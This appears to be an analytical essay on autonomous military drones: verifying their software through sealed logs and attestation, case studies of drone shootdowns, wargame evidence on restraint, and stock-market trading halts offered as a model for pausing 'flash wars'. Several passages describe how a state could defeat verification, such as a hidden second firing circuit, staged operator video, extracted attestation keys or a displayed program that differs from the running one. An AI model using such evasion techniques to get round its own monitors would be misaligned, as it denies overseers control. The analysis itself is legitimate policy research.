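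The trade-off looks severe for an autonomous drone, because an enemy who inspected the code that controls when it fires could also learn which sensor readings it relies on and what it mistakes for a target. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks states are unlikely to reveal the flaws of their military AI to adversaries, and adds that experts do not agree on how to test such systems even with full access. He suggests that states instead share information about the hardware they deploy. Rules about visible behaviour would also avoid exposing the code.

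### Sealing the record of an attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed checking what a weapon did instead of what it could do. Their scheme, in Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), assumes a treaty under which a person must order every attack. It would work as follows:

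1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The system computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record, and from which nobody can reconstruct it. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the order.
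3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment of firing.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the hashes. The state keeps the records.
5. Later, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack and computes the hash again. A match means that nobody has changed the record since. The order should also have come before the shot.

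Altmann suggests that the organisation could investigate attacks chosen at random or follow up suspicious ones. A reaction too fast for a human would be suspicious, as would a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

Such a scheme makes random sampling useful again. If 5 of 100 attacks had no human order and the organisation asks for 18 records at random, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one of the five. The state cannot change those records afterwards, because the inspectors already hold the hashes. To cheat safely, it would have to forge a convincing record for every illegal attack at the time of the attack, without knowing which records the organisation would later request.

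A hash cannot show that the original record was true. A state might film an operator pressing a button for a target that the machine had already chosen, or give the weapon a second firing circuit that bypasses the console. The glass box on the weapon is meant to detect shots independently, which would make the second trick harder. The first is partly a problem of defining what counts as a human decision. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of an operator's hands is weak evidence that anyone made that judgement.

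The scheme also depends on a working link between the operator and the weapon. A drone that loses contact would have to hold its fire, which removes one of the main military reasons for autonomy. Rivals that wanted to keep autonomous weapons could still seal records of what their drones detected and did, and use the records to investigate accidents.

Disclosure may also come too late. Altmann expects records to be withheld for months, until they no longer help an enemy, but two governments arguing over a collision may have only hours. He suggests that even without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that a recording is authentic. An owner who wanted to show that the collision was an accident could then release the log early. The rival could give the log some weight, because the owner could not have forged it after the collision.

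Hash functions are in everyday use, and armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, but the complete system remains a proposal. Altmann wrote in 2024 that it still needed development and testing, rules for drones that destroy themselves when they attack, and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

### Proving which code is running

A state could also use a hash to commit itself to a particular version of its software. It would add a long random number to the code, hash the two together, and give the hash to its rival. The random number would prevent the rival from testing guesses about what the code contained. After an incident, the state would show the code and the number to a neutral examiner, who would recompute the hash. If the two hashes matched, the examiner could be sure that the state had not rewritten the code since making the commitment.

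The commitment doesn't show what software the drone was running. That requires remote attestation, in which hardware in the drone reports on the drone's software. As the software loads, a security chip computes its hash. The rival sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash with a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The rival checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it already holds. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

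Many commercial computers can attest to the software they are running by signing a hash of it, but here the party suspected of cheating owns the drone and can take it apart. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the attestation keys from SGX, a security feature in Intel processors. An owner who obtained such a key could sign a hash of approved software while the drone ran something else. Tamper-evident casings would help because they show damage when opened, and nuclear inspectors have long used seals that work on the same principle. But an inspector has to return to check for damage, and damage from combat may look much like tampering.

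Even a trustworthy chip provides evidence only about the software it measured. The drone might contain a second computer, or accept new instructions after take-off. Who makes the chip also matters, because neither side would want the other's hardware inside its weapons. It might contain a tracking device or an off switch. Gubrud and Altmann propose making the glass box's design open to everyone to address this, though each side would still need to check that the manufacturer had followed the design.

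Because each method has gaps, recent proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six largely independent layers for checking rules on large-scale AI computing. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. Three methods that each catch 40% of violations will together catch 78% if they are independent, but only 40% if the same violations escape all three. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attacks. Their scheme is also designed for data centres with thousands of chips, which are much easier to find and visit than a drone at sea.

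Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find this hard if rivals are certain the United States will have such power, though combining political measures with technical breakthroughs might work. They are more optimistic if rivals are unsure of this, because partial reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war. The same reasoning could apply to drones, where a rival may need only enough evidence to justify waiting before it fires back.

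### Programs that read each other's code

If states could prove to each other which code their machines were running, the machines could cooperate in ways that people cannot. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) showed that cooperation can be stable even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting.

The simplest example is a program whose only instruction is to comply if the other program is identical to it and cheat otherwise. Under the earlier payoffs, cheating alone is worth 5, mutual compliance 3 and mutual cheating 1. If both owners submit this program, each receives 3. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program cheats and the first owner receives at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even though they meet only once.

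Exact matching is too fragile for real weapons, since one extra space in the code would end cooperation, and rivals would never run identical software. Later researchers designed more flexible programs, including a kind that complies if it can prove mathematically that the other program will comply with it. Two such programs can each find the proof, even if they are written differently, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the apparent circularity. Researchers have run small programs of this kind against each other. A drone's software is far larger, and much of it may be a neural network, about which it is difficult to prove anything.

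All of this depends on the displayed code being the code that runs. An owner could display the cooperative program but run one that always cheats, and would get 5 if the rival didn't notice. If the rival discovers the swap before acting, both cheat and the owner gets 1. Let a be the chance of that discovery. The swap then yields 5 − 4a on average and honesty yields 3, so honesty does at least as well only if a is at least 50%. If the programs meet only once, discovering the swap from a sealed log a month later is too late to change the outcome.

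Reading a rival's code also reveals everything that Coe and Vaynman say states want to hide. A zero-knowledge proof might help, since it can prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Some cryptocurrencies use such proofs to confirm that a payment is valid while hiding the amount. Proving that a drone's whole control system will always give way is a much larger task, and the owner would still have to show that the drone was running that system.

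Readable code does not always favour restraint either. Tennenholtz's result allows many stable outcomes, some much better for one side than the other. In a game of Chicken between two patrol boats, one owner could prove that its boat will hold course whatever happens. If the other boat's software can read that proof, its best response is to turn away, so both owners would have a reason to commit first.

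## When a drone is shot down or rammed

No government has yet settled a drone incident by examining the other side's code. When a Russian fighter struck an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023, the United States had the drone's video, and Russia denied that the two aircraft had touched. Nobody died, and the United States did not respond with force. Some researchers think such restraint is typical because leaders can accept the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. But if rivals can destroy drones with little risk of retaliation, they may do it more often.

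### The collision over the Black Sea

Two Su-27 fighters intercepted the unarmed drone in international airspace. They harassed it for at least half an hour, according to Michigan Public's *Despite downed drone, U.S. says it will keep flying near Ukraine* (2023). An American official counted 19 close passes, as Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea*.

The edited video shows two of these passes, which U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release* (2023) describes second by second. In the first, a fighter approached from behind and released fuel as it flew over the drone. This disrupted the video link but left the propeller intact. In the second, a fighter came closer and hit the drone, and the camera feed failed for about a minute. The picture then returned and showed a damaged propeller. The Americans then brought the drone down in the sea.

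Russia's defence ministry said its fighters had not fired or made contact, and that the drone crashed because of its own "sharp maneuvering", The Jerusalem Post reported. Moscow also complained that the drone was flying without a transponder in airspace that Russia had restricted for the war in Ukraine. The video makes the denial of contact hard to believe, but it cannot show what the pilot intended. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said the interception and aggressive flying were intentional but it was unclear whether the collision was, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Russia ratchet up their rhetoric over downing of drone* (2023).

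The first American statement, U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), leaned towards treating the collision as a mistake. In it, the US Air Force accused the Russians of "a lack of competence", and its commander in Europe said that both aircraft had nearly crashed. If the Russian pilot had died, Moscow would have had to account for the death as well as the loss of the drone.

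The two defence ministers spoke the next day, for the first time in five months. Lloyd Austin said American aircraft would keep flying wherever international law allowed. Sergei Shoigu blamed the United States for ignoring the flight restrictions and said Russia would respond "in kind" to provocations. Russia sent ships to look for the wreck, which lay perhaps 1,500 metres down. The Americans had no ships in the Black Sea, because Turkey had closed the straits to most warships, but they said they had taken steps to protect the drone's data.

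Within about a week American drones were flying further south, away from Crimea. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Drones Change Routes Over Black Sea After Russian Jet Incident* cites an official who told CNN that this was "to avoid being too provocative", though there was already "an appetite" to return to the old routes. Russia had gained some distance, at least for a while, without killing anyone. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that in August a Russian fighter approached another MQ-9 over the Black Sea, and that the defence ministry said the drone turned back.

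Shugart points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the Russian manoeuvres would have broken INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew. In his longer report for CNAS, he doubts that better rules would have prevented the collision.

### Three earlier losses

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider, a small uncrewed craft that measures ocean conditions, off the Philippines. China said it had removed a hazard to shipping. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days later. After the 2001 collision off Hainan, by contrast, an ambassador had to negotiate for eleven days to free 24 people. Under the 2014 US–China memorandum on encounters, neither side should salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but Shugart notes that its definitions appear to leave out uncrewed warships.

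A far more dangerous incident occurred on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 drone. The drone cost about $130 million, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him to expect 150 deaths, which he called disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. He also said a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead, as Lin-Greenberg recounts.

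The World (2022) concluded that the shootdown did not start a broader war because the drone had no crew. Trump's words support this, but they also show how close the United States came to killing people over a drone. The expected Iranian deaths mattered too, and he might have let the strikes go ahead if the planned targets had been empty.

Turkey's two shootdowns in the autumn of 2015 allow a closer comparison between a drone and a crewed aircraft. In October Turkey destroyed a drone that Lin-Greenberg identifies as Russian, and Moscow publicly ignored it. After Turkey shot down the crewed Su-24 the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Both shootdowns involved the same two governments and happened within weeks of each other, which rules out many other explanations for the different responses. But the crew was not the only difference, since Russia never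 had to admit that it owned the drone and could hardly deny owning the Su-24 after an airman died.

Governments have also held back after losing crews. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack. Restraint after the loss of a drone therefore does not prove that the government held back because no one was aboard.

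### Stray drones over NATO countries

On the night of 9 September 2025, around twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied aircraft shot down several of them. This was the first time a NATO member had fired shots during the war in Ukraine. Poland called for consultations with its allies, and Russia said it had not planned to hit any targets there.

NATO jets have since shot down drones over all three Baltic states, including one that belonged to a friendly country. A Romanian jet destroyed that drone, which was Ukrainian, over Estonia on 19 May 2026. French jets shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. Latvia's military said that Russian electronic warfare had sent it off course but did not name its owner, according to Space War's *French NATO jets shoot down stray drone in Latvia* (2026). An Italian jet shot down a third over Lithuania on 15 September. It had come from Belarus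 carrying explosives, according to *NATO Fighter Jets Shoot Down Drone In Lithuanian Airspace* (Weeks, 2026). *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026) reports that Italy's defence minister would say only that it "most probably" came from Russia.

A crewed bomber in the same place would have been much harder to explain as a stray. Drones do go astray, so a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can accept that explanation, and one testing its neighbour's defences can offer it falsely. The jamming also makes it harder to assign blame, because one state may have built and launched the drone while another sent it over the border.

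### Drones and a helicopter near Iran

Several incidents in 2026 involved the United States and Iran. On 3 February, an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone that had "aggressively approached" the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with unclear intent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US F-35 Shoots Down Iranian Drone near Aircraft Carrier*. Talks on Iran's nuclear programme remained scheduled for later that week, DroneXL (2026) reported.

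By June the United States and Iran had fought a war and were keeping an uneasy ceasefire. On 5 June American forces shot down four Iranian drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz and then struck Iranian radar sites, according to The New Indian Express's *US shoots down Iranian drones near Hormuz, launches retaliatory radar strikes* (2026). The United States used force even though it had lost nothing. A government may overlook the loss of its own drone and still use force when a rival sends drones towards it.

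Three days later a US Army Apache helicopter went down near the strait, and an American drone boat rescued both crew members. As the American response began, The Aviationist (2026) reported that officials believed an Iranian Shahed drone had brought the helicopter down but did not yet know whether Iran had targeted it. Trump said the United States "must" respond, and American aircraft struck air defences, ground control stations and radars. Iran then attacked American installations in neighbouring countries, which put the ceasefire on hold again, according to The Aviationist.

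If the drone hit the helicopter by chance, the escalation was accidental, and the Americans struck before they had established whether the hit was deliberate. But U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran's Attack on Apache* (2026) also cites recent attacks on American forces and commercial ships as reasons for the strikes.

Iran has also destroyed many American drones, including 30 MQ-9 Reapers by early July, according to an official cited in ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). In September it brought down at least two more drones within days, according to CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*. These losses are poor evidence about restraint because both countries were using force for many other reasons, which makes it hard to connect any strike, or the lack of one, to a particular drone.

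### Experiments with military officers

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew on board. Lin-Greenberg tried to isolate it with wargames at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in the autumn of 2017, which he first described in *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019). He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

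The four teams that lost a drone chose protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or shows of force, and none recommended a military strike. One of them moved its later flights further from the border and proposed a public condemnation, which is close to what the United States did over the Black Sea. All three teams that lost a crew recommended a strike, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

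The players' remarks suggest why. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one drone team agreed, while a colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, but thought a strike would provoke Katunia too much.

Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical inference, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that they were the three that lost a crew.

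The games could not separate the loss of a crewed aircraft from the death of its crew, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers. He told some of them that the aircraft was a drone and others that its pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose milder responses for the drone than for the crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The Apache incident fits this result, since both crew members were safe when the United States struck.

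All the players and surveyed officers were on the American side of an invented crisis, and no opponent replied to their moves. A president also faces voters and may be angrier, or more cautious, than a planning cell. The choice of drone mattered too. The Predator was old, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force retire it. Another said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify a strike or a special forces raid. A new autonomous drone might be that sensitive, because its software could reveal how a whole fleet behaves.

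### A half-rung on the escalation ladder

Strategists often picture a crisis as a ladder, with each rung a more serious act than the one below. CNAS calls uncrewed systems a possible "half-rung", because destroying one is more serious than a diplomatic protest but less serious than killing a crew. A leader who feels pressure to act can shoot down a drone, and the other side can absorb the loss or destroy a drone in return. Lin-Greenberg similarly argues that drones add new rungs, according to MIT News's account of his book.

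Shugart compares this to a pressure-release valve. He expects that in a serious crisis the United States and China might set aside rules protecting drones because both wanted a low-stakes way to show resolve. An agreement that treats an attack on a drone as seriously as an attack on a crewed aircraft may discourage interference in ordinary times but remove that low-stakes option when leaders most need it.

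Shooting down a drone also works as a half-rung on the escalation ladder only if both sides consider it about equally serious. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the first American plan for a response would have killed about 150 people. The United States launched a cyberattack instead, which was much closer in severity to the loss of a drone. An attacker also has to be sure that nobody is aboard, which may be difficult for a radar crew at night.

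### Milder incidents, but more of them

An extra step between peace and war makes it easier to stop escalating, but also easier to start. Lin-Greenberg calls leaders' greater readiness to start confrontations a moral hazard, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. The other side also has less reason to hold its fire. In a review, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University notes that officers in one of the book's surveys were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian drone as an equally threatening crewed jet.

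Suppose two rivals' aircraft meet 100 times a year. With crewed aircraft, one encounter ends in a shootdown, and a shootdown has a 20% chance of starting a serious fight, so there are 0.2 serious fights a year on average. If drones replace the crewed aircraft and are five times as likely to be shot down, there are five shootdowns a year. The total risk then falls only if each shootdown has less than a 4% chance of starting a serious fight. If the owner also flies three times as often because drones are cheap, there are 15 shootdowns a year, and the chance must be below about 1.3%.

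These figures are invented, apart from the factor of five, but they illustrate how much milder each incident must be. Four wargames are too few to establish anything so precise. Even if half of all such teams would have launched a strike after losing a drone, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four teams held back.

Alnajar criticises Lin-Greenberg for never judging how the two effects together change the total amount of violence. In the book, Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones can make it harder for rivals to find a peaceful settlement, but then suggests reconsidering limits on drone exports. Lin-Greenberg in effect replies that many countries now use drones and that the wider escalation people feared has often not followed. This is reasonable evidence about the typical incident, but weaker evidence about the rare one that starts a war, which could outweigh hundreds of harmless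 losses.

Restraint might not last if a state loses many drones. Lin-Greenberg expects a state to respond more forcefully once attacks seriously weaken its ability to operate, and a state with a small fleet would reach that point after fewer losses. Its rival might not know how many losses would provoke a stronger response until it had already inflicted them.

### When the drone can shoot back

Remote operators controlled most of the drones in these incidents, and none involved two armed autonomous systems meeting without operators. Over the Black Sea, the MQ-9 could not defend itself. An armed autonomous drone might have classified one of the 19 passes as an attack, fired at the Su-27 and killed its Russian pilot. The lack of an American crew would not have calmed Moscow.

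If both aircraft were uncrewed, nobody would die in the first losses. But the research on restraint concerns what people decide after a loss, when they have time to think. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour, and Trump had most of a day. Armed drones could exchange fire before anyone decided how to respond, and the fight could spread to a crewed ship nearby. Experiments on machine-speed decisions address this problem more directly.

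An owner could program restraint in advance, for example by having a drone leave the area after a first hit instead of firing back. A rival who learned of this rule could then attack the drone without drawing return fire, much as the Russian fighters could harass the MQ-9. CNAS notes that an adversary may provoke an uncrewed system just to see how it reacts, which reveals its programming if it is autonomous. Having the drone sometimes fire back would make it harder to exploit, but could turn an attempt to gather intelligence into a fight.

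## Trading halts for competing algorithms

Trading firms run competing programs that react to each other faster than their owners can follow, much as two armed drones might. When prices move too far, American stock exchanges halt trading for everyone at once. Most of the current rules followed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 9% before rebounding within minutes.

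### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The fund used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to a joint report that September by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

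Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, less than a twentieth of the fund's order, and began selling at 2:41. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings because they were largely passing the same contracts back and forth.

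The fund's program counted this as ordinary volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its sales target for the next minute was 900. If 50,000 did, the target was 4,500, even if the number of investors who wanted to buy had not grown.

At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts, according to testimony by CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade, according to the futures educator IFM. When trading resumed, buyers had returned, and the price then rose more than 40 points.

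The Chicago pause did not cover the stock exchanges, where many shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their own programs to pause when prices moved strangely, and as each one paused, fewer buyers remained. Some shares sold for a penny. By about 3:00 most prices had recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. Pausing everyone at once seems to have helped the futures market, while firms pausing one by one worsened the fall in shares.

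### Disputes about the cause

The regulators' account starts with the fund's order, but the order's size alone cannot explain the fall in price, because the fund sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the other 40,000 while it was rising.

CME Group also disputed that the futures market had driven share prices down. It pointed out that at the height of the crash, E-mini prices moved within a much narrower range than those of a large exchange-traded fund tracking the same index. IFM noted that E-mini volume was eight times the fund's, which most traders took as a sign that futures were leading. Neither fact settles the matter, since a market can absorb selling well and still be where it starts.

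Trading records show that the high-frequency firms behaved much as they had on the three previous days. They probably made the fall steeper, but no program had to malfunction to do so. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to this and to fraud. The authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash, but he had used the same tactic on many other days without a crash.

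The five-second pause worked without anyone knowing the cause. This makes such pauses attractive to rivals who cannot tell whether a machine's act was intended, because they can halt trading before they argue about blame.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

After the crash, the exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares. In April 2013 they began replacing these with price bands under the Limit Up–Limit Down (LULD) Plan. The exchanges calculate a reference price for each share, usually its average price over the previous five minutes, and allow trades only within a set percentage of it. For shares priced above $3, the limit for most of the day is 5% for large companies and 10% for smaller ones.

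Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $100. It can trade only between $95 and $105. If heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $95, a 15-second "limit state" begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take every share on offer at that price, or if the sellers withdraw. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges, which it can extend.

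The band also moves with the five-minute average, so if the average falls to $98, the limits become $93.10 and $102.90. A share can therefore still lose half its value in a day, but it cannot fall to a penny before anyone notices.

Separate rules halt the whole market. The exchanges adopted the first of these in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. Under the current version, all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the rest of the day. The first two halts do not apply at or after 3:25 p.m. In May 2010 the first threshold was 10% and did not apply after 2:30 p.m., so the flash crash could not have triggered it.

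The exchanges needed several attempts to find these numbers, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). In October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% stopped the market for half an hour. Prices kept dropping when it reopened, and 24 minutes later they reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The two low thresholds were so close together that they may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%, then lowered them again after 2010.

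### How the halts performed

Most limit states end without a pause, and more than 90% end within five seconds, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the price bands permanent. The order also cites SEC economists, who found that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings more than the earlier pauses had. Another analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares, but the SEC thought faulty reference prices might explain this, and a later rule change largely corrected those prices.

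The bands caused trouble on the morning of 24 August 2015. Other safeguards had delayed the opening of many shares in New York, so traders struggled to value the exchange-traded funds that held them. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counted 1,278 trading halts, of which 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Economists at the SEC found that a fund's size, usual trading volume and past volatility did not predict whether its trading would halt. Drones raise the same concern, that ordinary behaviour may be a poor guide to behaviour under stress.

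ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the halts had worked but that the exchanges had not coordinated their rules for reopening. Under rules that took effect in November 2017, no exchange may resume trading in a paused share until the exchange that listed it has held an auction. The exchanges also adopted common auction procedures, which allow more time and a wider range of prices when buy and sell orders do not match.

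Some evidence for this approach comes from March 2020, when some exchanges used such auctions to reopen after market-wide halts but Nasdaq did not yet do so. Funds on those exchanges were less likely than funds on Nasdaq to need another pause soon after reopening. The two groups of funds may have differed in other ways, but Nasdaq has since adopted the procedure for these halts too.

Fear of the pandemic triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th, the S&P 500 crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Staff at the exchanges and regulators opened a conference call before each halt and kept it open until trading resumed, so unlike the officers on the Syria deconfliction line, they could talk while the machines were stopped.

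The Chicago exchange did not receive the automatic halt signal. Its staff heard about each halt on the call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later, after roughly 4,400 more contracts had been traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began, while Chicago cancelled none.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group, made up of exchanges and advisers from large trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The group wrote in its summary that price swings settled near their January levels, but its data show that for most shares they settled only to the level of the other turbulent weeks that spring. All the large companies in the index did resume trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

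*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in trading around the same halts and finds more mixed effects. Prices swung more just after the market reopened, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) suggested that the halts may have slowed the slide, although the index still closed 7.6% down on the first day and 9.5% down on the second. Halts can give buyers time to return, but prices can still fall afterwards if investors have good reason to sell.

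The exchanges continue to test and revise the system. MIAX Pearl Equities' *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2025) required certain members to join that year's industry-wide test. The exchanges also publish regular statistics, and the LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* compares the year's limit states and pauses with those of 2024. The navies in INCSEA never published a comparable count of incidents.

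*Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* notes that the price bands do not apply outside regular hours, though an average of 1,282 stocks and funds traded overnight each day in April and May 2025. This gap matters more as overnight trading grows. 24X, a new exchange set up for nearly round-the-clock trading, joined the price-band plan that summer, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Amendment* (2025), but the plan still covered only regular hours.

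### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Critics of halts worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear getting stuck sell early and push prices to the threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the same market with and without a halt. In the market with a halt, price swings and trading increased as prices neared the threshold, which made the halt more likely. Their data fitted these predictions. Such data are hard to interpret, because prices also swing more in any crash that gets close to a threshold.

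The clearest failure was in China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute pause when its main index moved 5% and a closure for the rest of the day at 7%. Prices reached both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator then dropped the scheme. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. After the pause, as in the United States in 1997, only a small further fall would close the market, so anyone still holding shares had a strong reason to sell quickly. Individual investors also dominate the Chinese market, and they may panic more easily than professional firms.

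Evidence from March 2020, however, suggests that the halt thresholds did not strongly pull prices toward them. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders generally held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from one day. The halt that morning is not evidence either way because traders had only a second to react.

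The magnet effect probably depends on how the rules work. A 15-minute pause well short of a full closure gives traders less reason to rush. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that triggering halts by the size of price swings, instead of at a particular price, would also weaken the effect. Armies that know a ceasefire is coming face a similar temptation, and have often fought hard for ground in the last hours before it.

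### Why the exchanges can stop everyone

An exchange sees every order sent to it, and a common data feed combines prices from all the exchanges. Traders have little room to dispute whether the index has fallen 7%, because everyone relies on the same published figure. They do not have to trust each other's reports or reveal how their programs work.

The exchange also does not need those programs to obey. It stops matching buyers with sellers, so a program that ignores the halt can send orders but cannot trade, and the exchange does not have to inspect its software. The halt also removes the risk of stopping first. If one firm stopped selling on its own during a crash, its shares might lose value while its competitors sold theirs, but in a market-wide halt none of them can sell.

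Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. PolicyRisk's *NYSE National Fine-Tunes Trading Pauses* describes an August 2025 rule under which a halt begins when the listing exchange declares it, even if the message arrives late elsewhere. This lets the exchanges decide consistently which trades stand. But if a firm made a second trade to offset the risk of one that is later cancelled, it may be left with a loss on the second.

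Although the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq compete for business, they accept a common trading halt, partly because investors might leave a market that seemed unsafe. They also answer to the SEC, which approves their rules and can punish violations, but no regulator has comparable power over the United States and China.

### From flash crash to "flash war"

Paul Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that armed machines reacting to each other might cause a "flash war", just as trading programs could cause a flash crash in the stock market, and that battlefields have no circuit breakers. He also told 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in war.

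The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a version of the trading halt for autonomous weapons. An "escalation metric" would combine measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, every autonomous weapon would pause or scale back its attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. Treaties would require states to build this mechanism into their systems.

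The proposal acknowledges that its main difficulty is the lack of a central controller in combat. It also accepts that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold. An aggressor might also want to trigger the halt, for example to delay a counterattack just after seizing an island. The proposal suggests letting defenders respond proportionally, but in disputed territory both sides would claim to be the defender.

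Agreeing on the metric would also be hard. The exchanges have decades of daily prices, which show that the S&P 500 had fallen 7% or more below the previous close on only 16 days since 1962. No similar record exists for fights between autonomous weapons, so the first threshold would be little better than a guess. A low threshold would stop harmless encounters, and with a high one the halt might come too late.

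Something closer to an exchange might be possible in a small area, such as a disputed strait. A neutral operator could watch the area by radar and tell both sides to withdraw when their boats came too close or one fired. Each side could hide submarines or distant missiles from the operator, but both could check its readings of surface boats against their own sensors.

Stopping everyone at once would be harder. In 2020, trading stopped in New York a minute before it stopped in Chicago. If two groups of drones were each firing ten shots a second and one stopped a minute early, the other would fire 600 shots at it without reply. The operator could reduce this risk by broadcasting a coded permission to fire, without which neither side's drones could shoot. It could then halt both sides by ending the broadcast, and a drone that lost contact would stop by default. But jamming the broadcast would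 disarm both groups, which would favour whichever side had more weapons outside the scheme. Neither side could be sure that the other's drones needed the permission to fire.

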